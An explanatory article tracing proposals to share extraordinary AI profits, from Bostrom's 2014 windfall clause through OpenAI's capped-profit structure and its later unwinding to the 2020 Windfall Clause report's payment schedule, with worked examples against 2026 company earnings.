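# The Windfall Clause and early proposals to share the profits of AI

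## Why share AI profits in advance: the first proposals, 2014–2018

The Windfall Clause is a binding promise, made in advance by an AI firm, to donate a rising share of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched such a clause in 2014. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford University, developed the idea most fully. In 2019 OpenAI, later known for ChatGPT, pursued the same goal by capping what its investors could earn. No firm signed the Clause, and OpenAI removed its cap in 2025. Attention has since moved to other arrangements, including a fund of shares that the AI company Anthropic set up in October 2026 and proposals for the public to own part of AI companies.

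All of these schemes stem from the worry that AI could bring a handful of companies larger profits than any company has ever made, and that nearly all the money would go to their owners. Such profits are usually measured against gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) puts GWP at about $81 trillion for 2017. Windfall profits are annual profits that amount to a substantial part of GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues use 1% as a rough threshold, which in 2017 would have meant about $810 billion before tax. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, made profits equal to about 0.06% of GWP.

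Equity is ownership of a company, divided into shares. Shareholders have a claim on whatever remains after the company has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes. Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in their interest, so a promise to give profits away needs justification. In a charity, the duty is to the charity's purpose. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests.

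### Why a few firms might earn so much

The economic case starts with wages. When a company replaces a worker with a machine, it stops paying a wage, and the saving goes first to the company's owners. Whether workers in general lose depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap human for automated labour when the relative cost changes. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that if it is below 1, people and machines complement each other and wages rise as automation spreads. If it is above 1, firms can keep moving away from human work, so a smaller share of income goes to wages and a larger share to the owners of companies, machines and other assets. This widens inequality because far fewer people live from capital than from work.

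But cheap machine labour would produce a windfall only if some company could charge well above cost. If fifty companies sold equally good AI workers, competition would push the price down towards cost and customers would keep most of the gain.

In his research agenda *AI Governance* (2018), Allan Dafoe gave reasons to expect this. An AI service is expensive to develop but very cheap to supply to one more customer, which favours firms that are already large. A better system also attracts more customers, whose use generates data that improve the system. Dafoe pointed to search, social networking and online retail, where Google, Facebook and Amazon respectively had, in his view, effectively no rival. Such an industry tends towards a natural monopoly or an oligopoly. O'Keefe and colleagues added a reason specific to machine learning: a system may apply what it learns in one line of business to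 the next, which gives a company active in many lines an advantage over specialists. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe said that when there are few sellers, money moves from consumers to the shareholders of the technology's producers.

The same researchers qualified these arguments. If skills transfer badly from one field to another, AI might produce a separate monopoly in each industry rather than one giant firm. Algorithms that need less data, or strict privacy laws, would weaken the advantage of size. On jobs, O'Keefe noted that people have often wrongly predicted mass unemployment from new machines. He claimed only that the worry was plausible, which is enough to justify a promise that costs the firm little or nothing unless the profits arrive. The case depends more on market power than on job losses. Machines could displace millions of workers without making any single firm unprecedentedly rich,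 while a firm with a monopoly on some hugely valuable service could earn a windfall even with full employment.

Ordinary taxation would capture some of the profits, but O'Keefe and colleagues note that taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the state that levies them. Poorer countries could lose the chance to develop through cheap labour and factories, while having no claim on the tax revenue of the country where the winning firm was based. Dafoe also feared that states would compete for AI companies by cutting taxes. The early proposals therefore sought to benefit humanity as a whole and addressed companies directly.

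### Bostrom's common good principle and his clause

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about what might happen if machines became far more intelligent than humans. On page 254, Bostrom proposed the common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and be guided by ethical ideals that most people share.

Bostrom's moral argument for sharing is that whoever builds a superintelligence puts everyone on Earth at risk, including people who never agreed to it, so fairness requires at least that everyone also get part of the gain. This argument does not depend on any belief in equality. He also appealed to self-interest. If the observable universe is as empty as it looks, it holds more than one vacant galaxy for every living person, and most people would rather have one galaxy's worth of resources for certain than a one-in-a-billion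 chance of a billion galaxies. Bostrom granted two exceptions. Some people care about their rank, and no quantity of resources can put everybody first. Future technology might also let the rich buy things that money cannot buy now, such as a vastly longer life, which would give people more reason to want ever more than they have today.

He offered the windfall clause as an example of how a company could honour the principle and still make money. All profits up to a very high ceiling, "say, a trillion dollars annually", would go to shareholders and other claimants in the ordinary way. Profits above the ceiling would go to all of humanity evenly, or by some other universal moral criterion. The *Windfall Clause* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, credits him with the first proposal of this kind. He suggested a parallel rule for states, under which a country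 whose output exceeded, say, 90% of the world's would share out the excess.

A trillion dollars was about 1.2% of gross world product in 2017, so Bostrom's ceiling is close to the 1% threshold proposed in 2020. If a firm earned $2 trillion in a year, it would owe $1 trillion, or roughly $130 for each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, which is less than talk of jackpots suggests. A firm that earned $999 billion would owe nothing. Because owners would gain nothing from profit above the ceiling, they would have a strong reason to stop there or spend the surplus inside the company. Bostrom meant the clause as an illustration and spent one paragraph on it.

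### The argument for promising early

Why make such a promise decades ahead? Bostrom's answer, on page 253, borrows an image from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing their own place in society. In 2014 a veil of this sort hid the winner of any future contest in AI. O’Keefe later called the resulting promise an ex ante commitment, one that firms make before anyone knows who will have to pay. The argument has three premises:

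1. Nobody yet knows which firm will win.
2. An obligation that will probably never fall due is cheap to accept today.
3. Once a winner is in sight, the promise becomes expensive for the one firm that matters.

A simple example with invented numbers helps to test them. At the outset, there is a 1% chance that one of five firms will eventually earn $2 trillion in a year, and each firm is equally likely to be the one. All five have signed Bostrom's clause, so the winner would owe $1 trillion. Firm A's expected cost is the 1% chance of a windfall, times its one-in-five chance of being the firm that earns it, times $1 trillion.

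| Stage | Chance of a windfall | Chance that A earns it, if anyone does | Expected cost to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1% | 20% | $2 billion |
| Windfall near, firms level | 50% | 20% | $100 billion |
| Windfall near, A ahead | 50% | 80% | $400 billion |

The first premise holds by construction, but it gives the firms less reason to agree than the image of the veil implies. Behind a veil, people agree to share because each of them may turn out to be a loser who needs help. Under Bostrom's clause, the owners of the four losing firms would get about $130 apiece, like everyone else. If the five firms pooled the excess among themselves instead, each would receive $200 billion, which would be real insurance. So the veil gives ordinary people, and perhaps governments, a strong reason to want the clause, but for a firm it only divides the expected cost by five. Even that reduction depends on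 managers being modest about their firm's chances. If the managers of each firm put their own chances at 40%, which cannot be true of all five, they will all estimate the cost at $4 billion.

*Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Ginzburg, 2024) gives some formal support for acting early. It models a committee of two factions deciding on a project that will favour one of them, and they gradually learn which one as they wait. The project needs votes from both factions, so they approve it only while there is enough uncertainty about who will gain. The model only partly fits AI, because either faction can block the project, whereas an AI firm that refuses to sign a pledge can carry on with its business.

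If payment lies thirty years off and the firm discounts the future at 8% a year, the $2 billion shrinks to about $200 million, which a large company could accept without much thought. Bostrom called the clause "substantially costless", arguing that such remote scenarios ordinarily play no role in the decisions of managers and investors. But the clause also halves the value of the windfall to the firm, turning a chance of $2 trillion into a chance of $1 trillion. This hardly matters to a company with a large ordinary business, but it matters a good deal to a start-up whose investors put in their money for the small chance of an enormous return. The second premise is therefore weakest for the companies that aim most directly at transformative AI.

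The third premise holds up best, though in the table the danger comes earlier than Bostrom suggested. He stressed that the front-runner becomes harder to persuade as the finish approaches. Yet firm A's cost rises fifty-fold while the five firms are still level, only because the windfall has become likely. When A pulls ahead, its cost rises by a further factor of four. Firms that wait until the leader is visible have therefore missed most of the period when a promise is cheap. By then the other four firms would be glad to see A bound by a promise, but A no longer has a selfish reason to make one.

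The argument also needs a fourth premise, which the veil cannot supply, that the winner will keep its word. In *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one commenter expected everyone to favour the common good principle beforehand and nobody to share once they had the advantage. This objection defeats a mere declaration but is weaker against an enforceable contract, and it is also a reason to sign before anyone has the advantage. Bostrom saw the difficulty and called the clause a valuable guarantee only "insofar as the commitments could be trusted", but he did not explain what would make them trustworthy.

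He also saw drawbacks to moving early. A formal worldwide agreement looked hard to reach while few people took superintelligence seriously, and close collaboration might speed up the technology before anyone knew how to make it safe. He proposed starting with a loose moral norm that individuals and companies could adopt voluntarily. Governments could write it into laws and treaties later, after someone had refined it into "specific verifiable requirements".

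### Principles without a sum

Further statements of principle followed. Bostrom wrote *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, first drafted in 2016, with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn. They restate the fairness argument using the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She shares the risk, they argue, so she should also share the benefit. They then use the veil of ignorance to argue for an "insurance-like scheme" that would redistribute some of the gains. People value an extra dollar less as they grow richer, so most would do well to give up part of a possible fortune for protection against ending up with nothing.

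They added an argument from abundance to those in the book. They argued that opposition to a basic income would be much harder to sustain in an economy so large that 5% of its output could pay every person on Earth $40,000 a year and also provide excellent health care. Today the same policy would take a larger share of output and deliver far less. They calculated that world output would have to grow 50- to 75-fold, or about six doublings, to reach that size. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so at that pace this would take about two centuries. They expected advanced AI to shorten that time greatly.

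In such a world, whether a state gives anything matters more than exactly how much it gives. If it is rich enough to end poverty everywhere with 0.1% of its output, giving that 0.1% does nearly all the good, and going on to 10% adds comparatively little. The paper calls this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. Bostrom's 2014 clause took everything above a ceiling and nothing below it. A guaranteed small share that started much lower would suit the newer argument better. Bostrom and colleagues listed "universal benefit" among the qualities a good policy should have but left concrete options to further work.

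By then, the idea that AI's benefits should be widely shared was common among AI researchers. The Asilomar principles, drawn up at a conference in California in 2017, included one on shared prosperity. OpenAI had held a version of the idea from the beginning. According to Fortune's (2026) review of its filings, its stated goal in 2016 and 2017 included making sure that AI's benefits were "as widely and evenly distributed as possible".

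In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter whose first principle was "Broadly distributed benefits", though it did not say the benefits would be distributed evenly. OpenAI committed to using any influence it gained over the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty has legal force because a particular person or group can enforce it, but the Charter gives no one the right to do so on humanity's behalf. It also doesn't specify how much money would be shared, at what level of profit sharing would begin, or which body would receive the funds.

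In the same document, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, with a typical trigger being "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It made no comparably specific commitment about money. Eight years later, in *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), listed "universal prosperity" among the company's aims and suggested that governments might need to consider new economic models, but again gave no figure or recipient.

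OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2018 and had no profits to divide, so the omission had little practical effect. But the Charter also said that the mission would probably require "substantial resources". Within a year OpenAI was raising money from investors and had to settle in writing how much of any profits they could keep.

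## OpenAI's capped-profit company, 2019–2023

On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a new company that set a high limit on its investors' returns. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Once investors and employees had received their maximum, any further returns would belong to the original charity, which kept control and became known as OpenAI Nonprofit. Most of the staff, about 100 people, now worked for the company.

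### Why a charity took investors

A charity has no shares to sell, so it depends on donations. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk, one of its founders, and more than $90 million from other donors, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI later wrote that it had realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. Its attempt to build a system that could play the video game Dota had turned out to need far more computing power than it first imagined. Musk agreed about the scale, writing in one email, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

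At a conference in October 2019, Altman said that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised. For comparison, United Way, which calls itself the world's largest privately funded nonprofit, raises $4.6 billion a year (Vanian, 2019). OpenAI also wanted to offer its staff something like start-up equity.

An ordinary company could have met both needs, but its owners would have had a claim on all the profits, including the enormous ones AGI might bring. OpenAI wrote that no existing legal structure it knew of struck the right balance. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, later testified that he had never seen a structure like OpenAI's, according to the technology news site GeekWire.

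### Who invested and who decided

The first investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Many of the investment amounts became public only in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft came to trial. 24/7 Wall St.'s *University of Michigan’s $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion* (2026) puts the investments by Khosla and a fund tied to Hoffman at $50 million each. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round, and OpenAI said that later investors would have different caps.

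In a limited partnership (LP), a general partner makes the decisions, while limited partners put in money or work and share the profits. OpenAI Nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. The limited partners signed agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI printed warnings of this in large purple boxes at the start of the paperwork.

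The nonprofit's board had three employees (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and five outsiders, including Hoffman. His foundation was also an investor, so the rules on conflicts of interest mattered from the start. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time. Those with a stake could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including every decision to pay money out.

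An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, which GeekWire found in court filings, gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger. These decisions needed the consent of a majority of limited partners, weighted by contribution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the capital, and its share later reached 98%. One of its executives testified that Microsoft had never refused a request. The approval rights complicate OpenAI's claim, in its current account *Our structure*, that the nonprofit has always governed and controlled the for-profit.

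OpenAI had said it was willing to merge with another safety-minded organisation to avoid a race, even if its investors then got little or nothing. Under these terms, the investor with the most to lose from such a merger could have vetoed it, so the veto could still matter even though it went unused.

### How the money was to be divided

The cap limited the total an investor could receive to a multiple of the sum invested. OpenAI set the multiple at 100 for the first round and justified it by the size of the risk. Khosla's $50 million could bring in at most $5 billion. The University of Michigan's endowment had invested $20 million, and The Next Web reported that court documents gave its stake a "target redemption value" of $2 billion. That is exactly 100 times the investment, so it was the most Michigan could receive, although headlines presented it as what the stake was worth.

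To see how the split worked, suppose early investors put in $1 billion at a cap of 100 times, and later ones put in $10 billion at a cap of 10 times. The sums are illustrative, and the second cap is invented because OpenAI never fully published its later terms. Each group can receive up to $100 billion, so investors can receive at most $200 billion in total. Leaving employees aside, the nonprofit gets whatever the company pays out beyond that.

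| Total ever paid out | Investors receive | Nonprofit receives | Nonprofit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | $150 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| $1 trillion | $200 billion | $800 billion | 80% |
| $10 trillion | $200 billion | $9.8 trillion | 98% |

Bostrom's clause also had a ceiling, but it applied to each year's profits, while OpenAI's applied to total payouts over the life of the company. If the company in the example paid out $20 billion a year, its investors would reach their cap after ten years, and the nonprofit would receive every dollar from then on. Under Bostrom's clause the same company would never owe anything, because its annual profits would stay far below $1 trillion. Bostrom meant the excess for all of humanity, whereas OpenAI's would go to one charity whose board would choose how to spend it. OpenAI called its arrangement "an important first step" towards benefiting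 everyone.

The actual order of payment was more complicated than the example, and only parts of it are public. Michigan would reportedly be paid before Microsoft. According to the technology writer M.G. Siegler, Microsoft was entitled to 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment and 49% afterwards. These percentages affected how quickly Microsoft would reach its cap, when the payments would stop.

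The nonprofit also had a small claim of its own alongside the investors. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert witness for Musk, testified that the 2023 agreement treated the nonprofit's intellectual property as a $60.8 million investment and allowed it to earn $6.08 billion. That is 100 times the investment, the same multiple the first investors had. So at a total payout of $150 billion, the real nonprofit would probably have received something, though very little.

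None of these claims obliged OpenAI to pay anyone by a set date. Employees held their stakes through a separate company, Aestas, LLC (2023), which warned them in its April 2023 agreement that it might never make a profit. It was free to put all of the cash from OpenAI's business back into research. Payment of the nonprofit's residual could be delayed in the same way.

### What later investors got

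OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected to offer lower multiples as it made progress, since later investors would be taking less risk. It negotiated each cap separately. In 2021 Altman said the cap was "single digits now". The forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* interprets this as referring to new investments. It prefers to describe OpenAI as a company that tends to negotiate profit caps rather than as a "capped-profit company". This fairly corrects the many accounts that give 100 times as the cap for every investor.

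Microsoft is the investor about which most is known. Quartz (2026) reports that it invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. The 2023 investment went into OpenAI Global, LLC, a successor company that OpenAI had formed in December 2022. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) takes the $92 billion figure from Microsoft planning documents of early 2023. That target is an average of about seven times the $13 billion Microsoft invested.

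Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous dossier compiled from court papers, breaks the figure down. It lists $20 billion for Microsoft's first $1 billion investment, or 20 times the amount invested, and $12 billion and $60 billion for the two later investments, or 6 times each. An anonymous dossier is weak evidence by itself, but the three amounts add up to the $92 billion that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed in court.

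Schizer put the total that OpenAI had to pay on all such claims at $275 billion, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). The largest claim, $150 billion, belonged to the employees' company. Microsoft's claim was $92 billion and the nonprofit's was $6 billion, which leaves about $27 billion for everyone else. The three first-round investments mentioned above would account for $12 billion of that, so the figures are consistent. They suggest that OpenAI's own staff stood to receive more than all its outside investors combined.

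Schizer objected that the nonprofit's direct claim was only about 2% of the total, while Microsoft's was 15 times as large, and asked whether Microsoft's contribution had really been worth that much more. Nadella answered that Microsoft might have received nothing. Schizer's comparison also leaves out the residual, which was the nonprofit's main potential gain. The strength of his criticism depends on how likely OpenAI was to pass $275 billion, a threshold that one provision raised each year.

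### A cap that grew by 20% a year

The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, and The Economist repeated the claim that year. According to a forum post that cited both outlets, OpenAI had never discussed or acknowledged the change. Evidence at the trial in May 2026 confirmed it. Musk's lawyer questioned Nadella about a January 2023 memo from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to the company's board, and GeekWire reported that the 20% increase appeared in a footnote.

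It is unclear how much of the money the increase applied to. In court, Musk's lawyer applied it to the whole $92 billion, which would double in just under four years. In the dossier, it applies only to the $60 billion due on the 2023 investment, so Microsoft's total would take about five years to double. The Economist wrote as if the first-round cap of 100 times would also rise. The table shows the effect of 20% annual growth in each case if OpenAI pays out nothing in the meantime.

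| Limit | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap of 100 times | 100 times | 619 times | 3,834 times |
| Investors' maximum in the example above | $200 billion | $1.24 trillion | $7.67 trillion |
| Microsoft's maximum, if all of it grows | $92 billion | $570 billion | $3.5 trillion |
| Microsoft's maximum, if only the 2023 part grows | $92 billion | $404 billion | $2.3 trillion |

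In the earlier example, the nonprofit received $800 billion from a total payout of $1 trillion. If that payout came after ten years of growth in the caps, the nonprofit would get nothing. If the payout were $10 trillion after twenty years, it would get $2.3 trillion instead of $9.8 trillion. Schizer also said in court that the yearly increases for investors would come out of the residual.

There is a reasonable case for letting the cap grow somewhat, because a fixed cap is worth less the longer an investor has to wait. For someone who wants a return of 20% a year, $60 billion paid in twenty years is worth about $1.6 billion today, a poor return on $10 billion. OpenAI wanted investors to be patient and insisted on its right to reinvest everything, so they could fairly ask for compensation. But growth at 20% shifts the whole cost of delay to the nonprofit. While OpenAI reinvests, the investors'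 maximum keeps rising, and the nonprofit's share of the company's value increases only if that value rises faster than 20% a year, which few large companies manage for long.

The provision also bears on an early worry about OpenAI LP. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, the blogger Alex Irpan (2020) collected objections people had raised to the company, including that nobody could be sure the cap of 100 times would not later become 1,000. At 20% a year, it would pass 1,000 in the thirteenth year. Irpan also asked what would prevent further slides towards an ordinary for-profit company. The cap existed for the public's benefit, but it was a term in private agreements between OpenAI and its investors, to which the public was not a party.

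### Whether the cap could ever bind

OpenAI's case for the cap rested on the possibility of extreme success, in which case it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. Brockman said that "all but a fraction is returned to the world" in that event, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. On this view, who owns the trillions that might come afterwards matters far more than whether investors make 20 times their money or 100.

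In an email of July 14, 2019, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If the dossier is right, Microsoft's cap on its first billion was $20 billion, and very few companies are worth that much. Hood expected Microsoft to profit mainly from selling computing services to OpenAI, and the cap did not apply to those sales.

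The two views are partly compatible. A company that merely did very well would give the nonprofit next to nothing, as the first row of the payout table shows. The views differ on whether OpenAI could realistically grow beyond that, and its later valuations provide a rough test.

Fortune (2026) reported that Khosla's $50 million bought 5% of the company, which implies a total value of about $1 billion. A 5% stake reaches the $5 billion cap once the company is worth $100 billion. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's plans, says OpenAI was worth $157 billion by October 2024. New investors dilute old ones, so at that valuation Khosla would have hit the cap only if it still held at least 3.2%. By April 2026 the valuation was $852 billion (PBS, 2026), and a stake of 0.6% would have been enough. The cap of 100 times would therefore probably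 have begun to limit first-round investors' returns within about seven years, at a valuation that several technology companies had already passed.

The claims that OpenAI had to pay before the nonprofit received any residual totaled $275 billion. That was well above the company's $157 billion valuation but only about a third of its later $852 billion valuation. Even if every claim had grown by 20% in both 2025 and 2026, the total would have been $396 billion, leaving more than $450 billion of the later valuation for the nonprofit.

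The $852 billion figure is a valuation, based on what investors will pay for a stake in future profits, whereas the residual required actual cash. OpenAI had also already replaced its capped claims with ordinary shares, in October 2025, and investors might have paid less for a company that still had a cap. Still, Hood's doubt looks much weaker now than it did in 2019. The growth provision is a better reason to doubt that the nonprofit would have collected, because the cap could have grown faster than even a very successful company that kept reinvesting its profits for decades.

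The best-known AI companies founded after OpenAI LP chose a different form. In May 2025 OpenAI said that the public benefit corporation had become standard among developers of AGI, naming Anthropic and Musk's xAI. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes Anthropic's stated purpose, to develop advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This purpose does not limit what shareholders may earn. OpenAI could impose such a limit because a charity already owned the technology and could set terms before admitting investors. A company with existing ordinary shareholders would have had to persuade them to give up part of what they owned.

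## What the Windfall Clause of 2020 proposed

Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe wrote the 2020 report. The centre that published it was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. OpenAI helped to fund the project and, as the researchers disclosed, also employed O'Keefe. The researchers thought the Clause promising enough to investigate, but were "not very confident that, all things considered, it ought to be adopted". They expected a debate about it to be useful even if it ended in rejection.

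The signatory is the firm that makes the promise. The distributor is the other party to the contract, and it receives and spends the money. "Profits" means income before income tax. A country or a university could in principle be a signatory, but O'Keefe and colleagues wrote mainly about private companies, because these led AI development and their directors' duties to shareholders raised particular legal questions.

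In a shorter conference paper, O'Keefe and colleagues define windfall profits by their cause, as profits that no firm could earn without transformative breakthroughs in AI. The full report defines them by size alone. Both versions base payments on the size of a company's profits, so an oil company that signed would owe money on its oil profits. The advantage is that nobody would have to work out how much of a company's profit came from AI, a question accountants could dispute for years.

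### The windfall function

The windfall function sets how much a signatory owes at each level of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues listed six requirements for the function before sketching an example.

| Requirement | Meaning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Outsiders can easily check what a firm owes | Prevents costly disputes and earns the firm public credit |
| Scale-sensitivity | The amount depends on the size of the world economy at the time | A profit that looks enormous today might look modest in a much larger economy |
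| Adequacy | Payments are large enough for the problems they address | Small gifts would do little about mass unemployment or extreme inequality |
| Pre-windfall commitment | Small payments begin before profits reach windfall level | Firm and distributor get practice while little money is at stake |
| Incentive alignment | A firm always keeps more by earning more | Otherwise it would hold its profits down |
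| Competitiveness | A signatory can still invest and compete | Otherwise firms that refused to sign would win |

Bostrom's clause of 2014 falls short on three of these requirements. It set a fixed sum of money as the ceiling, required nothing from firms below it, and let them keep nothing above it. The requirements also conflict. Higher payments are more adequate but leave a signatory less to invest, and O'Keefe and colleagues admitted that early payments might discourage firms from signing.

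Their illustrative schedule works like an income tax, with a separate rate for each bracket of profit. The table below converts the brackets into dollars using the IMF's projection of GWP for 2026, which is $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates (*World Economic Outlook*, 2026).

| Profits as a share of GWP | Rate on profits within the bracket | The bracket in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $126 billion |
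| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $12.6 trillion |

The 1% rate matches the share of pre-tax earnings that a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity, and the 20% rate is just below the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%. O'Keefe and colleagues compared the upper brackets to a second layer of taxation. They found it hard to imagine any firm reaching the top bracket, because even with what they called an unusually high profit margin of 20%, it would need half of all the revenue in the world. That margin no longer looks unusual, since the chip maker NVIDIA reported operating income equal to 67% of its revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026. At NVIDIA's margin, a firm would reach the top bracket with revenue equal to about 15% of GWP, still far more than the revenue of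 any existing company.

In the first of their two worked cases, a signatory earns 2% of GWP. It owes nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% of the next 0.9%, and 20% of the remaining 1%:

(0 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.209% of GWP

That is about 10% of the firm's profits. At the GWP projected for 2026, the firm would earn $2.5 trillion and pay $264 billion.

The second case takes place in 2060, close to the median date by which AI researchers in one survey expected machines to outperform people at every economically relevant task. A signatory earns $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. It owes:

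- nothing on the first $268 billion;
- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion;
- 20% of the last $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, again about 10% of profits. For comparison, Americans gave $428 billion to charity in 2018. Bostrom's clause, with its ceiling of a trillion dollars, would have taken $4 trillion from the same firm, about eight times as much as the 2020 schedule. The 2020 schedule would take much less from owners than its top rate of 50% suggests. A firm that earned a tenth of world output would pay 18% of its profits, and one that earned a fifth would pay 34%.

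The schedule would also raise little from a group of rich firms. Suppose five AI companies each earned 0.9% of GWP, or 4.5% between them. At 2026 values they would owe about $50 billion in total, while a single firm with the same combined profits would owe $895 billion. Under the economic arguments behind the Clause, AI would lead to either a monopoly or an oligopoly, but the schedule would reliably raise large sums only from a monopoly. Lowering the threshold would help, as would adding up the profits of all signatories before applying the brackets. Both changes would raise the cost of signing, and rival firms might find the second hard to accept.

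Fast growth could reduce the payments too. O'Keefe and colleagues took the $268 trillion figure from an OECD forecast and noted that advanced AI might make the economy larger than that. If GWP in 2060 were $1,000 trillion, a profit of $5 trillion would be only 0.5% of GWP, and the firm would owe $40 billion instead of $488 billion. The reduction makes sense if most people have become much richer, since the firm's profit then matters less, but it makes less sense if the growth has gone mainly to the owners of AI companies, which is the situation the Clause is meant to address.

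### What companies would owe in 2026

In 2018, only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, passed the 0.1% threshold. It earned about $111 billion when GWP was $85.8 trillion, so it would have owed about $250 million. Apple came second with $59.5 billion and would have owed nothing. Both profit figures appear to be after tax, but the report defines profits as income before tax, so Aramco's true obligation would have been higher.

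Technology companies have since caught up. NVIDIA's operating income (profit before tax, interest and gains or losses on investments) was $63.7 billion in one quarter of 2026 and $77.5 billion in the next. Those two quarters total $141 billion, above the 2026 threshold for a full year. Google's parent, Alphabet, had an operating income of $40.6 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Multiplying a company's latest quarterly figure by four gives a rough annual rate.

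| Company and measure | Annual rate | Share of GWP | Owed under the schedule | Growth needed to reach 1% of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, operating income | $310 billion | 0.25% | $1.8 billion | 4.1 times |
| Alphabet, operating income | $162 billion | 0.13% | $360 million | 7.8 times |
| Alphabet, with net investment gains from two quarters | $253 billion | 0.20% | $1.3 billion | 5.0 times |

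The third row includes a gain of $99 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on Alphabet's stakes in companies including Anthropic and SpaceX, according to *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In the following quarter Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on such holdings. Because the Clause defines profits as income before tax, such gains would count, and Alphabet could owe cash on shares it had not sold. If the shares fell in a later year, the schedule would not entitle it to a refund. A working contract would need a rule for these gains, perhaps counting them only when the shares are sold.

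The leading AI developers are still far below the 1% line of $1.26 trillion. Alphabet's total revenue is about $510 billion a year, so it would fall well short even if it had no costs. OpenAI's entire value in April 2026 was $852 billion, which is also below the line. NVIDIA is closest, but it mainly sells the hardware on which others develop AI. If only the companies that build the leading models had signed, the Clause would not cover the largest AI profits made so far.

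In 2018 Apple's profits would have had to grow fourteen-fold to reach 1% of GWP. NVIDIA's would now have to grow about four-fold, or nearly five-fold if measured after tax, as Apple's were. O'Keefe and colleagues thought a firm would probably stay in the 1% bracket long enough to get used to making small payments before the large ones began. NVIDIA's operating income more than doubled in the year to October 2026. At that pace it would pass through the rest of the bracket in about two years, though companies of its size rarely keep up such growth.

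These sums also depend on how the world economy is measured. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the contract to name a body such as the World Bank to supply the figure, and used market exchange rates for 2018. The IMF also publishes a figure adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, $222.8 trillion for 2026. Using it would raise every threshold by about 76%, and Alphabet's operating income would no longer reach the first one. A contract can easily specify the measure at the start, but a firm that could reopen that choice later would stand to gain billions of dollars.

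### Other ways to set the obligation

O'Keefe and colleagues sketched several alternatives to the brackets. The simplest would use different thresholds and rates, or a rate that rises smoothly, though outsiders would find a smooth rate harder to follow.

Another would tie payments to a company's market value, the total price of its shares. Managers can easily reduce reported profits, but shareholders will object if they push the share price down. However, a company might have to pay in a year when it made no profit, and AI start-ups with high valuations and heavy spending would be most at risk of this. Share prices also move quickly, so the contract would have to use an average over a long period. Alphabet was worth roughly $4 trillion at the market close on October 28, 2026. After it published its results that evening, its shares fell by 10%, a loss of more than $400 billion.

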